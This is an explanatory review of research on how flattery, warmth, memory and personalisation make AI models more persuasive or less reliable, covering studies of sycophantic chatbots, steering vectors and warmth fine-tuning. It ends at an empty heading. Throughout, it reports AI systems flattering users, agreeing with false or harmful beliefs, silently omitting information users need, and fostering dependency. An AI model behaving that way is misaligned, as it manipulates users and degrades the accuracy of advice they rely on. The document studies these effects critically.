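Bystanders aren't always hostile, however. Cavazza and Guidetti, in *Captatio Benevolentiae*, asked 63 Italian students to read a speech by a fictional candidate for student representative. In one version, he added that he had always valued the students of their department. Students who read that version rated him higher than those who read the speech without the praise. They didn't write down more thoughts about the speech, or a larger share of favourable ones, so the compliment doesn't seem to have worked by making them consider his message more carefully. In a second experiment, flattery improved the candidate's ratings even when students read him praising a different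 audience. Both experiments measured opinions of the candidate, not of his proposals.

Praise can also increase compliance, either directly or by making the speaker more likeable, according to work by Grant, Fabrigar and Lim (2010) that Cavazza and Guidetti cite. One possible direct route is obligation. Rogers and colleagues describe people feeling indebted after a compliment and wanting to reciprocate, much as Regan's participants did after Joe gave them a cola. If so, praise could increase compliance without much increase in liking. Cavazza and Guidetti also cite sales research in which compliments worked less well, or backfired, when customers suspected an ulterior motive.

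### Compliments that people see through

Suspicion of flattery may not protect people for long. In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta gave participants a department store leaflet that complimented their fashion sense. According to the Hong Kong university where they did the research (HKUST, 2010), participants who had only five seconds to answer each question rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity much more favourably than those who could take their time. Chan and Sengupta argue that a compliment immediately makes people feel good, and that this feeling remains even after they have had time to think about the store's motives and discount it.

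In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. Chan and Sengupta had predicted this because they expected the good feeling to outlast the sceptical second thoughts. One of their studies had only 55 students, according to HKUST, and if the coupon experiment was about that size, the true gap could be far smaller than 26 points.

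By contrast, the likeable administrator in Chaiken's study lost some of his influence within ten days. But Chaiken measured opinions about the topic he discussed, whereas the coupon came from the store that had flattered people. A good feeling about a store may last longer than an opinion adopted from a likeable stranger.

A third experiment tested whether flattery makes people ignore facts. When participants read that the store had drawbacks such as high prices or a narrow range of clothes, their considered opinion of it fell but their quick reaction didn't. They had evidently taken in the bad news, but flattery preserved a feeling about the store, and such feelings may affect behaviour. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that quick reactions predicted people's stated likelihood of buying from the store better than considered opinions did. It adds that flattery had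 more effect on people who had just written about something they wanted to change in themselves, and less on people who had written about a trait they valued. An assistant's compliments might therefore work best on users who feel bad about themselves.

### Praise from a computer

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested whether flattery works when it comes from a computer. In their study, 41 people worked with a computer on a cooperative task. Some received praise they believed reflected the quality of their work, some received praise they knew was unrelated to it, and the rest got plain feedback. People in both praise groups were in a better mood than those who got plain feedback, and thought better of the computer and of their own performance, with little difference between the two praise groups.

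With about 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between earned and unearned praise. Later studies partly support its findings. According to *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson*, Johnson and Gardner found that people reacted to a computer's flattery as they would to a human's, but only if they had a lot of experience with computers. This is a little surprising, because we might expect experienced users to be harder to flatter. Lee found that flattery improved people's impressions of a computer and of its performance.

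Those computers gave stock compliments, but a language model can praise something the user actually wrote, which makes it harder to tell that the praise is unearned. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that people generally don't see strategic motives behind praise from AI. That could make AI flattery more effective than a salesperson's, at least until the user remembers, as Leila might, that a retailer is paying for the assistant.

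### Praise with and without agreement

To learn what praise does by itself, researchers have to vary it separately from agreement. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot was either complimentary or neutral. After asking for the participant's opinion, it either argued for that opinion or kept presenting both sides. Participants then rated its authenticity, answering questions such as whether it was pretending just to please its users.

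| Chatbot | Rated authenticity (1 to 7) | Participants who kept or strengthened their view |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary, agrees | 3.55 | 67.9% |
| Complimentary, presents both sides | 4.03 | 60.4% |
| Neutral, agrees | 4.09 | 72.9% |
| Neutral, presents both sides | 3.71 | 57.1% |

Agreement made the chatbot seem more authentic when it was neutral, but less authentic when it gave compliments. Among participants who got both compliments and agreement, 26 expressed scepticism in their written comments, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". A participant who got agreement without compliments thought the chatbot agreed because he was making good points. These results suggest people may be quicker to notice false agreement when an assistant also compliments them.

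Compliments made the chatbot feel more like a social partner, which went with higher trust. They backfired mainly when the chatbot also agreed with everything, because it then seemed less authentic, which went with lower trust. The complimentary chatbot that still presented both sides seemed about as authentic as the neutral one that agreed. This is encouraging if an assistant praises Daniel but still warns him about the rent, though it is slightly worrying for Daniel if the praise is inflated.

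The experiment did not cleanly separate praise from agreement. Sun and Wang's instructions for the complimentary chatbot included the phrase "You're absolutely right!", which expresses agreement as well as praise. Participants also rated the complimentary chatbot only 0.16 points more complimentary and friendly than the neutral one, on a seven-point scale.

Nor did the conversations change participants' attitudes to driverless cars on average. The last column of the table includes everyone whose view stayed the same, so it does not by itself show that agreement entrenched people's views. The average change was slightly smaller with the agreeing chatbots (0.34 and 0.40 points) than with the balanced ones (0.45 for both).

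Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) make a clearer comparison in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a personal conflict based on a real post whose author Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They read an AI reply that either endorsed the author's behaviour or disapproved of it, in either a warm, humanlike style or a neutral, machinelike one. They then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

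Endorsement raised people's sense of being in the right by about 2 points on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to make amends by 1.3. The warm style had no significant effect on either, alone or in combination with endorsement. The margin of error on the effect of endorsement suggests that the experiment could reliably detect a style effect of about half a point, so style may still have a smaller effect. The style consisted of emotion, informality and personal connection, so the result applies better to warmth in general than to praise in particular.

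Endorsement increased people's belief in the AI's integrity, but significantly less when the reply was warm. This fits Sun and Wang's finding that an assistant seems less genuine when it is both effusive and agreeable. However, warmth didn't weaken the endorsement's effect on people's judgements of themselves. In a further experiment with 801 people, which labelled the replies as human or AI, people trusted the supposed human more, but endorsement swayed them about equally either way. Trust is therefore a poor guide to how much an assistant influences someone.

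Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those whose chatbot took their side felt about 1 point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends than those whose chatbot disapproved, and said they were more likely to use it again. Participants' letters to the other person contained an apology or an admission of fault in 75% of cases after disapproval and 50% after endorsement. The experiments compared endorsement only with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite.

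Agreement can also make an assistant seem warm. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic with a chatbot that was either extroverted or introverted and argued for or against a motion. People rated the chatbot as warmer, more competent, more trustworthy and more persuasive when it shared their opinion. Matching the chatbot's personality to theirs had little or no benefit. Someone who describes an assistant as friendly may therefore be responding partly to its agreement.

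False agreement is less attractive when people can catch it. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), Maria Victoria Carro studied 100 people doing a task with a language model. Those whose model agreed with false factual claims relied on it 58% of the time, and their trust in it fell, while trust rose in the control group. Cheng's participants couldn't look up an answer, because whether someone was right in a quarrel is a matter of judgement. Daniel's case is in between, because he could check the arithmetic on his rent but not whether he has a rare instinct for business.

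### Beliefs about oneself

Most of this research measured liking, trust or compliance. Sun and Wang did measure attitudes to driverless cars, and Cheng and colleagues measured moral judgements, but neither study found that a friendly manner changed them. The clearest sign that praise can change a belief comes from Fogg and Nass, whose participants thought more highly of their own performance after praise they knew was unearned.

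That belief matters because Daniel's decision depends on how good he thinks he is as well as on the rent. Telling him that he is a born entrepreneur could also harm him later. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite research, much of it on children, that links praise for ability to a sense of worth that depends on success and to less resilience after failure. Praise for effort tends to go with greater persistence. If the same is true of adults praised by chatbots, inflated praise could encourage Daniel to sign the lease and then make it harder for him to recover if the café lost money. None of these chatbot experiments tested whether people heed an accurate warning when it comes with inflated praise.

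## Remembered details and weeks of conversation

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a few minutes, and the chatbot had little information about the user. Many people now use the same assistant for months, and it keeps a record of what they tell it. This record could make the assistant more persuasive, either because its advice fits users better or because they feel that it knows them. People comply more readily with someone who remembers their name, but chatbots that tailor their arguments to people's backgrounds have usually been little or no more persuasive than chatbots that don't. In a four-week trial, a sociable manner made people more attached to an AI model, while memory of past conversations made little difference. The researchers have not reported whether the manner or the memory changed participants' opinions.

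### How an assistant remembers

Talking to someone does not normally change a language model, so the company that runs it has to store details elsewhere and supply them to the model in later conversations. The model's reply may or may not mention them.

According to OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, ChatGPT can save facts that a user explicitly asks it to keep, such as a name or a diet, and can also draw on earlier chats. Someone who once mentioned liking Thai food may therefore get a Thai suggestion when they ask what to have for lunch. ChatGPT began using all past conversations in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*.

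OpenAI calls the method behind this change "dreaming". The system goes through old chats in the background and picks out things to keep. The older system mostly saved details when given a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July, and its notes tended to go out of date. With the newer method, users no longer have to decide what the assistant should remember, though they can switch the feature off.

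*PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models handle long-term memories, reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually add a fixed set of memories to the model's input at the start of each conversation, instead of retrieving memories for each question. The evidence comes from people who extracted the assistants' hidden instructions. If this is right, the input includes remembered details such as a user's job and hobbies even when the question is about something else.

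A model can use a remembered detail without mentioning it. The Decoder describes a page where users can see what ChatGPT has stored about them, sorted into categories such as work and travel. They can correct an entry or choose "Don't mention this again". It is unclear from the label whether a detail the assistant no longer mentions can still affect its advice.

### What a remembered detail can do

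Suppose Leila returns to the retailer's website in winter to ask about heaters. The assistant has kept three details from her first visit: her bedroom is small, she works as a nurse, and the damp was keeping her awake. Because her bedroom is small, it could recommend a cheaper, less powerful heater, which would be better advice. Because she is a nurse, it could explain the thermostat by comparing it to the way the body regulates its temperature, without changing the advice. It could also ask whether she is sleeping better, which has nothing to do with heaters but may make her feel that the assistant knows her.

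Each of these effects can occur without the other. An assistant can give Leila better advice by silently picking the right heater, without seeming to know her. It may also seem to know her because it asks about her sleep, even if it recommends the same heater to everybody. A shop that found memory increased its sales would still have to vary these uses separately to learn why.

Memory doesn't always improve advice. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) finds that a stored preference can lead an assistant to leave out information that a user needs for a decision, without telling them. A Gemini model did this in 16% of replies at baseline, 64% when its memory contained the preference, and 40% when it had a long memory without the preference. Adding a line about the user's background, such as having left school at 15 or having a low income, had little effect on most of the models. A user who feels well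 understood may therefore be getting worse advice than a stranger would.

People notice when a machine remembers them. In *M2HRI* (2026), about 15 participants talked to robots with and without long-term memory. With memory, the robots seemed more aware of participants' preferences, by 3.27 standard deviations, and the conversation seemed more natural, by 0.80. The first effect is very large, but the sample was small, and people would be expected to feel that a robot knows their preferences when it recalls them. Neither rating shows whether participants would take more of a robot's advice.

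### Remembering a name

The best evidence that remembering can win compliance comes from studies of requests between people. *What's in a Name?* (Howard, Gengler and Jain, 1995) reports three experiments in which someone asked people to buy something. In the first, people were more likely to agree if the person asking had remembered their name. Forgetting the name did not make them less likely to agree, so remembering it seems to have raised compliance above the level for neutral treatment.

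The other two experiments suggest why remembering people's names makes them more compliant. People took it as a compliment, and this accounted statistically for their greater compliance. Howard and colleagues also varied how likely the person was to remember the name and how much participants needed to feel good about themselves, and the results supported the same explanation.

*The Name Remembrance Effect* (Howard and colleagues, 1997) describes students' tendency to comply more with a professor who remembers their names. On the researchers' account, students comply to return the compliment, which would make this an effect of obligation more than liking.

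It is unclear how much of this carries over to an assistant. A professor with hundreds of students has to make an effort to learn a name, so remembering it implies that the student matters. A shopping assistant reads the name from Leila's account, and she probably knows that. If the compliment lies in the effort, a chatbot that recalls her name is hardly complimenting her. Still, participants in Fogg and Nass's experiment responded to praise from a computer even when they knew it had nothing to do with their work, so we can't assume that people discount an empty gesture. The retailer could test this cheaply by having the assistant greet only half of its returning customers by name.

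### A debate with a well-informed opponent

Research on personalised AI persuasion has mostly tested whether facts about a person help a model choose or frame its arguments. The result most favourable to personalisation comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In their study, 900 Americans held ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these details astutely to argue more convincingly.

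Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers then compared the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent afterward, using debates between two people without personal information as the baseline.

| Opponent | Change in odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
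| GPT-4 without personal information | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Only GPT-4 with personal information did detectably better than a human. The odds were about 49% higher for GPT-4 with the information than for GPT-4 without it (1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.49), a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.04). The result is striking because the information consisted of six facts that a stranger could often guess, but a single comparison this close to the threshold needs replication.

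Some of the advantage of GPT-4 with personal information also came from avoiding a shift seen in all the other conditions. In those, people tended to finish the debate more attached to the side they had argued for, whatever their opponent wrote. This fits Tomaino's view that arguing strengthens the arguer's own opinion.

When the researchers looked separately at topics on which people tend to hold strong opinions, the effect of personalisation was no longer significant. The estimate was still +64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%. The experiment had too few debates on each kind of topic to establish whether personalisation works on these ones.

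The personal details probably didn't work by making people feel known. GPT-4 wrote only a sentence or two at each stage, and the researchers had told it not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. Its writing style was also much the same with and without the details. Salvi and colleagues suspect that it raised different issues with different people, as a salesperson might mention running costs to one customer and noise to another. If so, their result is evidence for the effect of better-fitting arguments rather than of rapport.

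### Why the other studies found less

The election experiments by Lin and colleagues, described earlier, show how a study can overestimate the effect of personalisation. According to Yazan and colleagues, the chatbots in the first three experiments tailored their answers to participants' stated political preferences. When Lin's team looked back over the conversations, personalisation appeared to be the most effective strategy. They then ran a fourth experiment, whose control group received unpersonalised answers, and found no significant difference between the groups.

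The earlier pattern may have had another cause. People who tell a chatbot more give it more to personalise with, and they may also be easier to persuade. Randomly assigning people to personalised answers or a control group removes this problem. Lin's fourth experiment doesn't rule out an effect of personalisation, but it is a better guide than the analysis it corrected.

Other studies have also found little or no clear benefit from personalising political messages. Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write messages using up to nine facts about the recipient, and *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that these were no more effective on average than a good generic message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for customised messages either. In the three large political experiments by Hackenburg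 and colleagues, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale.

These results make it unlikely that basic demographic facts give a chatbot a large advantage on average. They are weaker evidence about an assistant with a long memory. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argue that tailoring a message to someone's age or party shouldn't work if that person doesn't consider it important, and that researchers should use deeper characteristics such as personality or moral values. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accept that their finding may be a lower bound, since they tried only one model and one way of prompting it.

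*Persuasion with Large Language Models* goes further and argues that it is more useful to ask which kind of tailoring helps, and by how much, than whether personalisation can help at all. A system that knows about its audience can do anything an uninformed system can, including sending the generic message. This is true of the best possible system, but real ones can make poor use of what they know. In the flood-barrier experiment, references to people's backgrounds made the neutral assistant less persuasive.

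The same survey counts the conspiracy dialogues of Costello and colleagues as personalisation, because the AI answered each person's own reasons for believing a theory. Using memory for such reasons seems more promising than using it for demographics. If Daniel told his assistant in the spring that he was afraid of wasting his thirties in an office, that remark would be more useful for talking him into the café than his age and employment status.

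### Turning a model's sociability up and down

None of these experiments gave people time to get to know a chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The sample matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session, then answered further questions roughly a month later.

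The researchers randomly varied how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user, the subject of the conversations, and whether the model had information from earlier ones. At the high end of relationship-seeking, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences, disclosed more about itself over time and showed personal interest in the user. At the low end, it was cold and formal. The subject was either the user's emotional and personal life or UK policy. For half of the participants, another model summarised each conversation, including the person's preferences and feelings and any advice given, and the researchers added these summaries to the instructions for later conversations. For the other half, every conversation started afresh.

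Researchers would usually make a model friendlier by instructing it to be friendly. Kirk and colleagues used a *steering vector* instead. As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

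Steered activations = original activations + λv

Here v is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. The model behaves as usual when λ is zero, becomes more relationship-seeking when λ is positive, and becomes more relationship-avoiding when λ is negative. The trial used values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

To find v, the researchers assembled about 16,000 examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same conversation. They looked for the vector that did most to favour the first reply over the second. For each pair, they wanted a high value of

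log(P₁(seeking) / P₀(seeking)) − log(P₁(avoiding) / P₀(avoiding))

P₀ is the probability that the original model gives a reply, and P₁ is the probability after adding the vector. The first term is large if the vector makes the relationship-seeking reply much more likely, and the second is small or negative if the vector makes the other reply less likely. The researchers also trained the vector to have the opposite effect when they subtracted it.

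This method allows finer, more even changes in dose than instructions do, and it is harder for users to undo. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, for example by telling the model to act more like a tool, models following instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of relationship-seeking rose steadily with the dose, and the text remained coherent.

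Besides changing tone, the vector made relationship-seeking versions more sycophantic. The average score on standard sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ, so the difference there would have been smaller. But Eder and colleagues showed that people tend to find a chatbot warmer when it agrees with them, so some of the trial's effects may come from agreement.

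### Less charm and more attachment

The table shows the average effect of the two relationship-seeking versions compared with the two relationship-avoiding ones. It also shows the effect of discussing emotional subjects instead of policy. All figures are points on 0–100 scales.

| Participants' rating | Relationship-seeking model | Emotional subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
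| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Felt understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

People liked the relationship-seeking models more but did not find them more helpful. Appeal and attachment peaked at a moderate setting, around λ = 0.5, and fell at the most effusive setting. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the *uncanny valley*, the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. They also had another AI score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the typical 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28, slightly closer to the most appealing setting than to zero.

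In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because participants had tired of the relationship-seeking models and partly because they had warmed to the relationship-avoiding ones. Companies that choose between models by asking users to rate single conversations would miss this change, and would probably make their assistants friendlier than people want over a month.

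Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Relationship-seeking models raised this rating by 6 points on average. Sadness grew over the four weeks for everyone, and somewhat faster with more relationship-seeking models. People also felt less understood over time, and this decline was steeper with those same models.

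Kirk and colleagues interpret the pattern using a distinction from addiction research between *liking* something and *wanting* it, since people can crave something they enjoy less and less. About 23% of participants showed this combination, and relationship-seeking models produced roughly one additional case for every 23 people. The researchers call it a sign of dependency formation, which is a strong term because they classified people only by whether each rating tended to rise or fall, so a slight change in each direction was enough. The rise in sadness also came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, and people can be sad to lose something even if they had come to enjoy it less.

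Participants' behaviour also gave some evidence of attachment. At the end, they could say goodbye to the model or finish at once. They earned a fixed wage, so saying goodbye took unpaid time, and 44% did it. The share was highest for moderately relationship-seeking models, but it was also raised at the coldest setting, so on average the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models did not differ detectably.

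The effect on reliance was small, and the reliance score only partly measured whether people followed advice. One of its two questions asked whether people had acted on the model's advice or used its information that week, and the other asked whether they wished they could discuss problems with it between sessions. Talking about personal matters raised the score three times as much as a relationship-seeking manner did. People may act on advice about their own lives more often than on an argument about housing policy simply because they can do more about their own lives.

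A far larger effect was that people came to see the model as more of a friend, though on average they still thought it more like a tool. This view had formed by the end of the first week and then stayed about the same. A sense of friendship with an AI may therefore develop quickly, but the effect on reliance was modest, so people who see an AI as a friend won't necessarily obey it.

### Feeling known without memory

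Participants could easily tell whether the model had a memory. Those whose model had one rated the model 83.6 out of 100 on average for seeming to remember their previous conversations, compared with 33.0 for the rest. Yet memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful participants found the model, or on their wellbeing. It raised ratings of how much the model seemed like a friend by only 3 points, about a fifth as much as a relationship-seeking manner did.

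Relationship-seeking models also seemed to remember people even when they had no memory of earlier conversations. Among participants whose models had no such memory, those with a relationship-seeking model rated its memory 13.2 points higher than those with a relationship-avoiding one. A remark such as "that sounds like you" suits almost anyone, but users may take it as a sign that a friendly model knows them. Rules that focus on what companies store may not address this effect, because people can feel known by an assistant that has stored nothing about them.

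The trial may still understate the effect of memory, because participants chose their subjects from a menu, and a summary of one day's conversation about one policy would be of little use in the next day's conversation about another. Someone who consults an assistant for months about the same illness or failing business has more to gain from not having to explain it again. The trial also tested memory as a whole, so it can't show whether recalling a useful fact has a different effect from asking how someone has been sleeping.

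### What happened to people's opinions

About half of the participants discussed UK policies with a model that argued for them, and rated their support for each policy before and after the conversation. But Kirk and colleagues do not report whether support changed, or whether it changed more when the model was relationship-seeking or had a memory.

The researchers also tested influence each week by having participants discuss moral dilemmas, whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether to continue with the study. They are saving those results for a separate paper. The trial has so far shown that a relationship-seeking manner affects liking and attachment over four weeks, but not that it makes a model more persuasive.

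After a month with a relationship-seeking model, people did give more credence to the idea that AI is really conscious, by 4.9 points, though most still doubted it. A single session had no detectable effect. The effect after a month may have little to do with liking the model. Participants may have been responding to its expressions of emotion and claims of lived experience, which are a kind of evidence, however misleading.

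### Changes within one person

Surveys can follow people for longer, and with the assistants they already use. In *Tool or Social Actor?*, Klein and Utz (2026) surveyed active users of conversational AI four times, starting with 618 people and ending with 485. At any one time, how far people saw the AI as a social actor instead of a tool was associated with how credible they found it, partly through how much they enjoyed using it and how intelligent it seemed. Whether they mainly typed or spoke to it showed no such association.

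We would expect this pattern if a social bond made people more trusting, but it could also arise because some people are both more sociable and more trusting than others. Klein and Utz therefore used a model that separates stable differences between people from changes within each person. If the bond causes the trust, someone who sees their assistant as more of a companion than they usually do should later enjoy it more and find it more credible. Klein and Utz found no support for such effects over time.

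The null result is evidence against the simplest explanation, that months of friendly use steadily make an assistant more believable, but it doesn't rule out an effect. Any change may happen within days and be over before the next questionnaire, much as the sense of friendship in Kirk's trial settled within a week. In long-time users, most of the change may already have happened. A user could also rate the assistant as equally credible in every questionnaire while adopting more and more of its opinions.

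### An assistant people have known for months

No published experiment appears to compare how well an assistant persuades people who have used it for months with how well it persuades new users. Some studies have followed people for weeks or months, but they measured how long the effect of a short conversation lasts. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, participants' moral judgements shifted after they talked to a persuasive chatbot and had shifted further two weeks later, while an ordinary chatbot produced no change. The drop in conspiracy beliefs that Costello and colleagues found also lasted. If someone consults an assistant every day, such lasting changes could accumulate.

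A familiar assistant may be more persuasive for several reasons. It can draw on what has persuaded a person before. If its advice has turned out well, the person has good grounds to trust it. They may also be less on guard. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants in Lin's election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, whereas someone who asks their usual assistant about a ballot measure probably expects information.

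Familiarity could also weaken an assistant's influence. Its charm may wear off, as it did in Kirk's trial, and a regular user has more chances to catch its mistakes. Whether familiarity strengthens or weakens influence overall probably depends on the assistant and on how often users can check its advice. Kirk's weekly tests could show whether a model's influence grows over four weeks. To test for changes over a year, researchers would have to randomly assign people to assistants with or without memory, and have each assistant make the same case for the same decision early on and again many months later.

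## What training for warmth does to accuracy

Making an assistant friendlier can change how often it is right, and therefore how far people should trust it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five language models to write more warmly. All five made more mistakes, especially when users were sad or already believed a wrong answer. A later experiment suggests that some of the added mistakes may have come from the retraining itself. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when an update meant to improve ChatGPT's personality led it to endorse harmful and delusional statements. Researchers have since made models warmer with little loss of factual accuracy, but those models became less honest under pressure.

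### Tone and content

Most of the experiments described so far, including the flood-barrier one, deliberately kept the facts the same. A company can't fix the content in advance for an assistant that answers millions of different questions. It usually makes the assistant friendlier by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on examples of good replies, or by giving it a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions the model receives with every conversation.

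Either method can change the content of a model's answers. Fine-tuning adjusts the same internal numbers that determine the model's factual claims, and friendly examples alone don't prevent those claims from changing. The text that models learn from may also link warmth with agreement, because people who want to seem kind often soften bad news and avoid contradicting others. A model also writes its reply a piece at a time, and each piece depends on the ones before it. If the reply opens by telling someone they are right to trust their instincts, a blunt correction becomes less likely.

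Suppose the damp in Leila's bedroom comes from a leaking gutter, and she writes that a dehumidifier should sort it out. A neutral assistant tells her to mend the gutter first. An assistant trained to be warm might give her the same advice more kindly, or it might tell her that she is right. Its total influence on sales therefore has two parts:

Total effect = [S(warm, same advice) − S(neutral, same advice)] + [S(warm, changed advice) − S(warm, same advice)]

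S is the share of customers who buy. The first bracket is the effect of tone with the content fixed, and the second is the effect of the content that changed along with the tone. Suppose 20% of customers with leaking gutters would buy from the neutral assistant, 24% from one that gave the same advice warmly, and 40% from the one the company actually trained. Tone would then account for 4 points of the increase and content for 16.

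The two parts can interact. In the quiz by Yazan and colleagues, people seemed more willing to accept a wrong answer from a warm chatbot, and the formula would count that under content. Content may well be the larger part. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues that varied both, endorsing people's behaviour changed how they judged that behaviour, while a warm style had no detectable effect. So even a slight increase in agreement could matter more than the friendly tone that came with it.

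### Five models trained to be warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues started with 3,667 pairs of messages and replies from 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply as if it came from the user's "closest and most supportive friend", while keeping every factual detail. They told it to use empathy, reassurance, informal language and the word "we", and to validate users' feelings. Validating feelings is close to endorsing what users think, so the instructions weren't purely about tone. The researchers compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals, then used the full set to fine-tune two Llama models, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o itself.

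To measure how warm the models became, they used a score based on how likely a piece of text is in different company:

Warmth = log P(text after "The friend said") − log P(text after "The stranger said")

P is the probability that GPT-2, an older language model, assigns to the text after those opening words. A high score means the text sounds more like a friend than a stranger. The full score also uses similar pairs, such as a mentor and an examiner. Warmth rose most during the first two passes through the training examples, so the researchers compared each model after two passes with its original version. Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

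The models then answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The final version of the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026), reports that the original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made.

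| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Retraining models to be warmer raised their odds of an error on plain questions by about half. The increase was largest for medical questions (8.6 percentage points) and smallest for general knowledge (4.9). The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives an example. Most models will confirm that coughing to prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm one called coughing "an interesting response" and went on to say how fascinating it was.

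The gap widened when users expressed false beliefs, which is evidence of sycophancy. But when users hadn't suggested any answer, the warm models still made well over half as many extra errors as when users expressed a false belief. So much of the problem was ordinary inaccuracy, which users can't avoid by withholding their opinions.

The abstract gives a much higher figure, with warm models' error rates 10 to 30 percentage points above the originals'. The overall average and the averages for all four tests are below that range. The range seems to describe particular combinations of model, test and message, especially ones where the user stated a false belief. For someone asking a plain question, 7 points is a better guide. The models also differed widely. On a chart of changes by message type, the scale runs to a loss of 25 points for Qwen 32B but only 6 for GPT-4o.

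A press release by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) adds to the confusion between percentages and percentage points by describing the warm models as up to 30% less accurate. A model that falls from 80% correct to 50% has lost 30 percentage points, but it is 37.5% less accurate.

### What the controls rule out

To test whether retraining had simply damaged the models, Ibrahim and colleagues gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. For most of the models, this rules out a general loss of knowledge, reasoning or safeguards. It also means a company relying on these standard tests would have missed the problem.

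The warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, and shorter answers tended to contain more errors. But when the researchers adjusted for length, warm training still added 7.0 points to the error rate.

They also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. This is good evidence that the accuracy losses weren't an inevitable result of the conversations or of fine-tuning itself. According to the 2025 version, the researchers made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual errors GPT-4o introduced while adding warmth would probably have remained in the cold replies, so they are unlikely to explain the warm models' errors.

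Cold training is not a neutral comparison, because practice at giving short, direct answers could improve a model's performance on factual questions and hide some damage from retraining. The cold GPT-4o's training was also unstable, so the researchers had to train it more gently than the warm one, which makes that comparison less even than the others.

Finally, the researchers used a system prompt to ask three of the original models for warmth, without fine-tuning them. A prompt can't erase what a model learned, so any loss of accuracy must have another cause. The losses were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning, though they reached 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B when the user stated a false belief. Asking for warmth can therefore reduce accuracy on its own, but fine-tuning may have reduced it further in ways unrelated to warmth.

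### Warmth or retraining?

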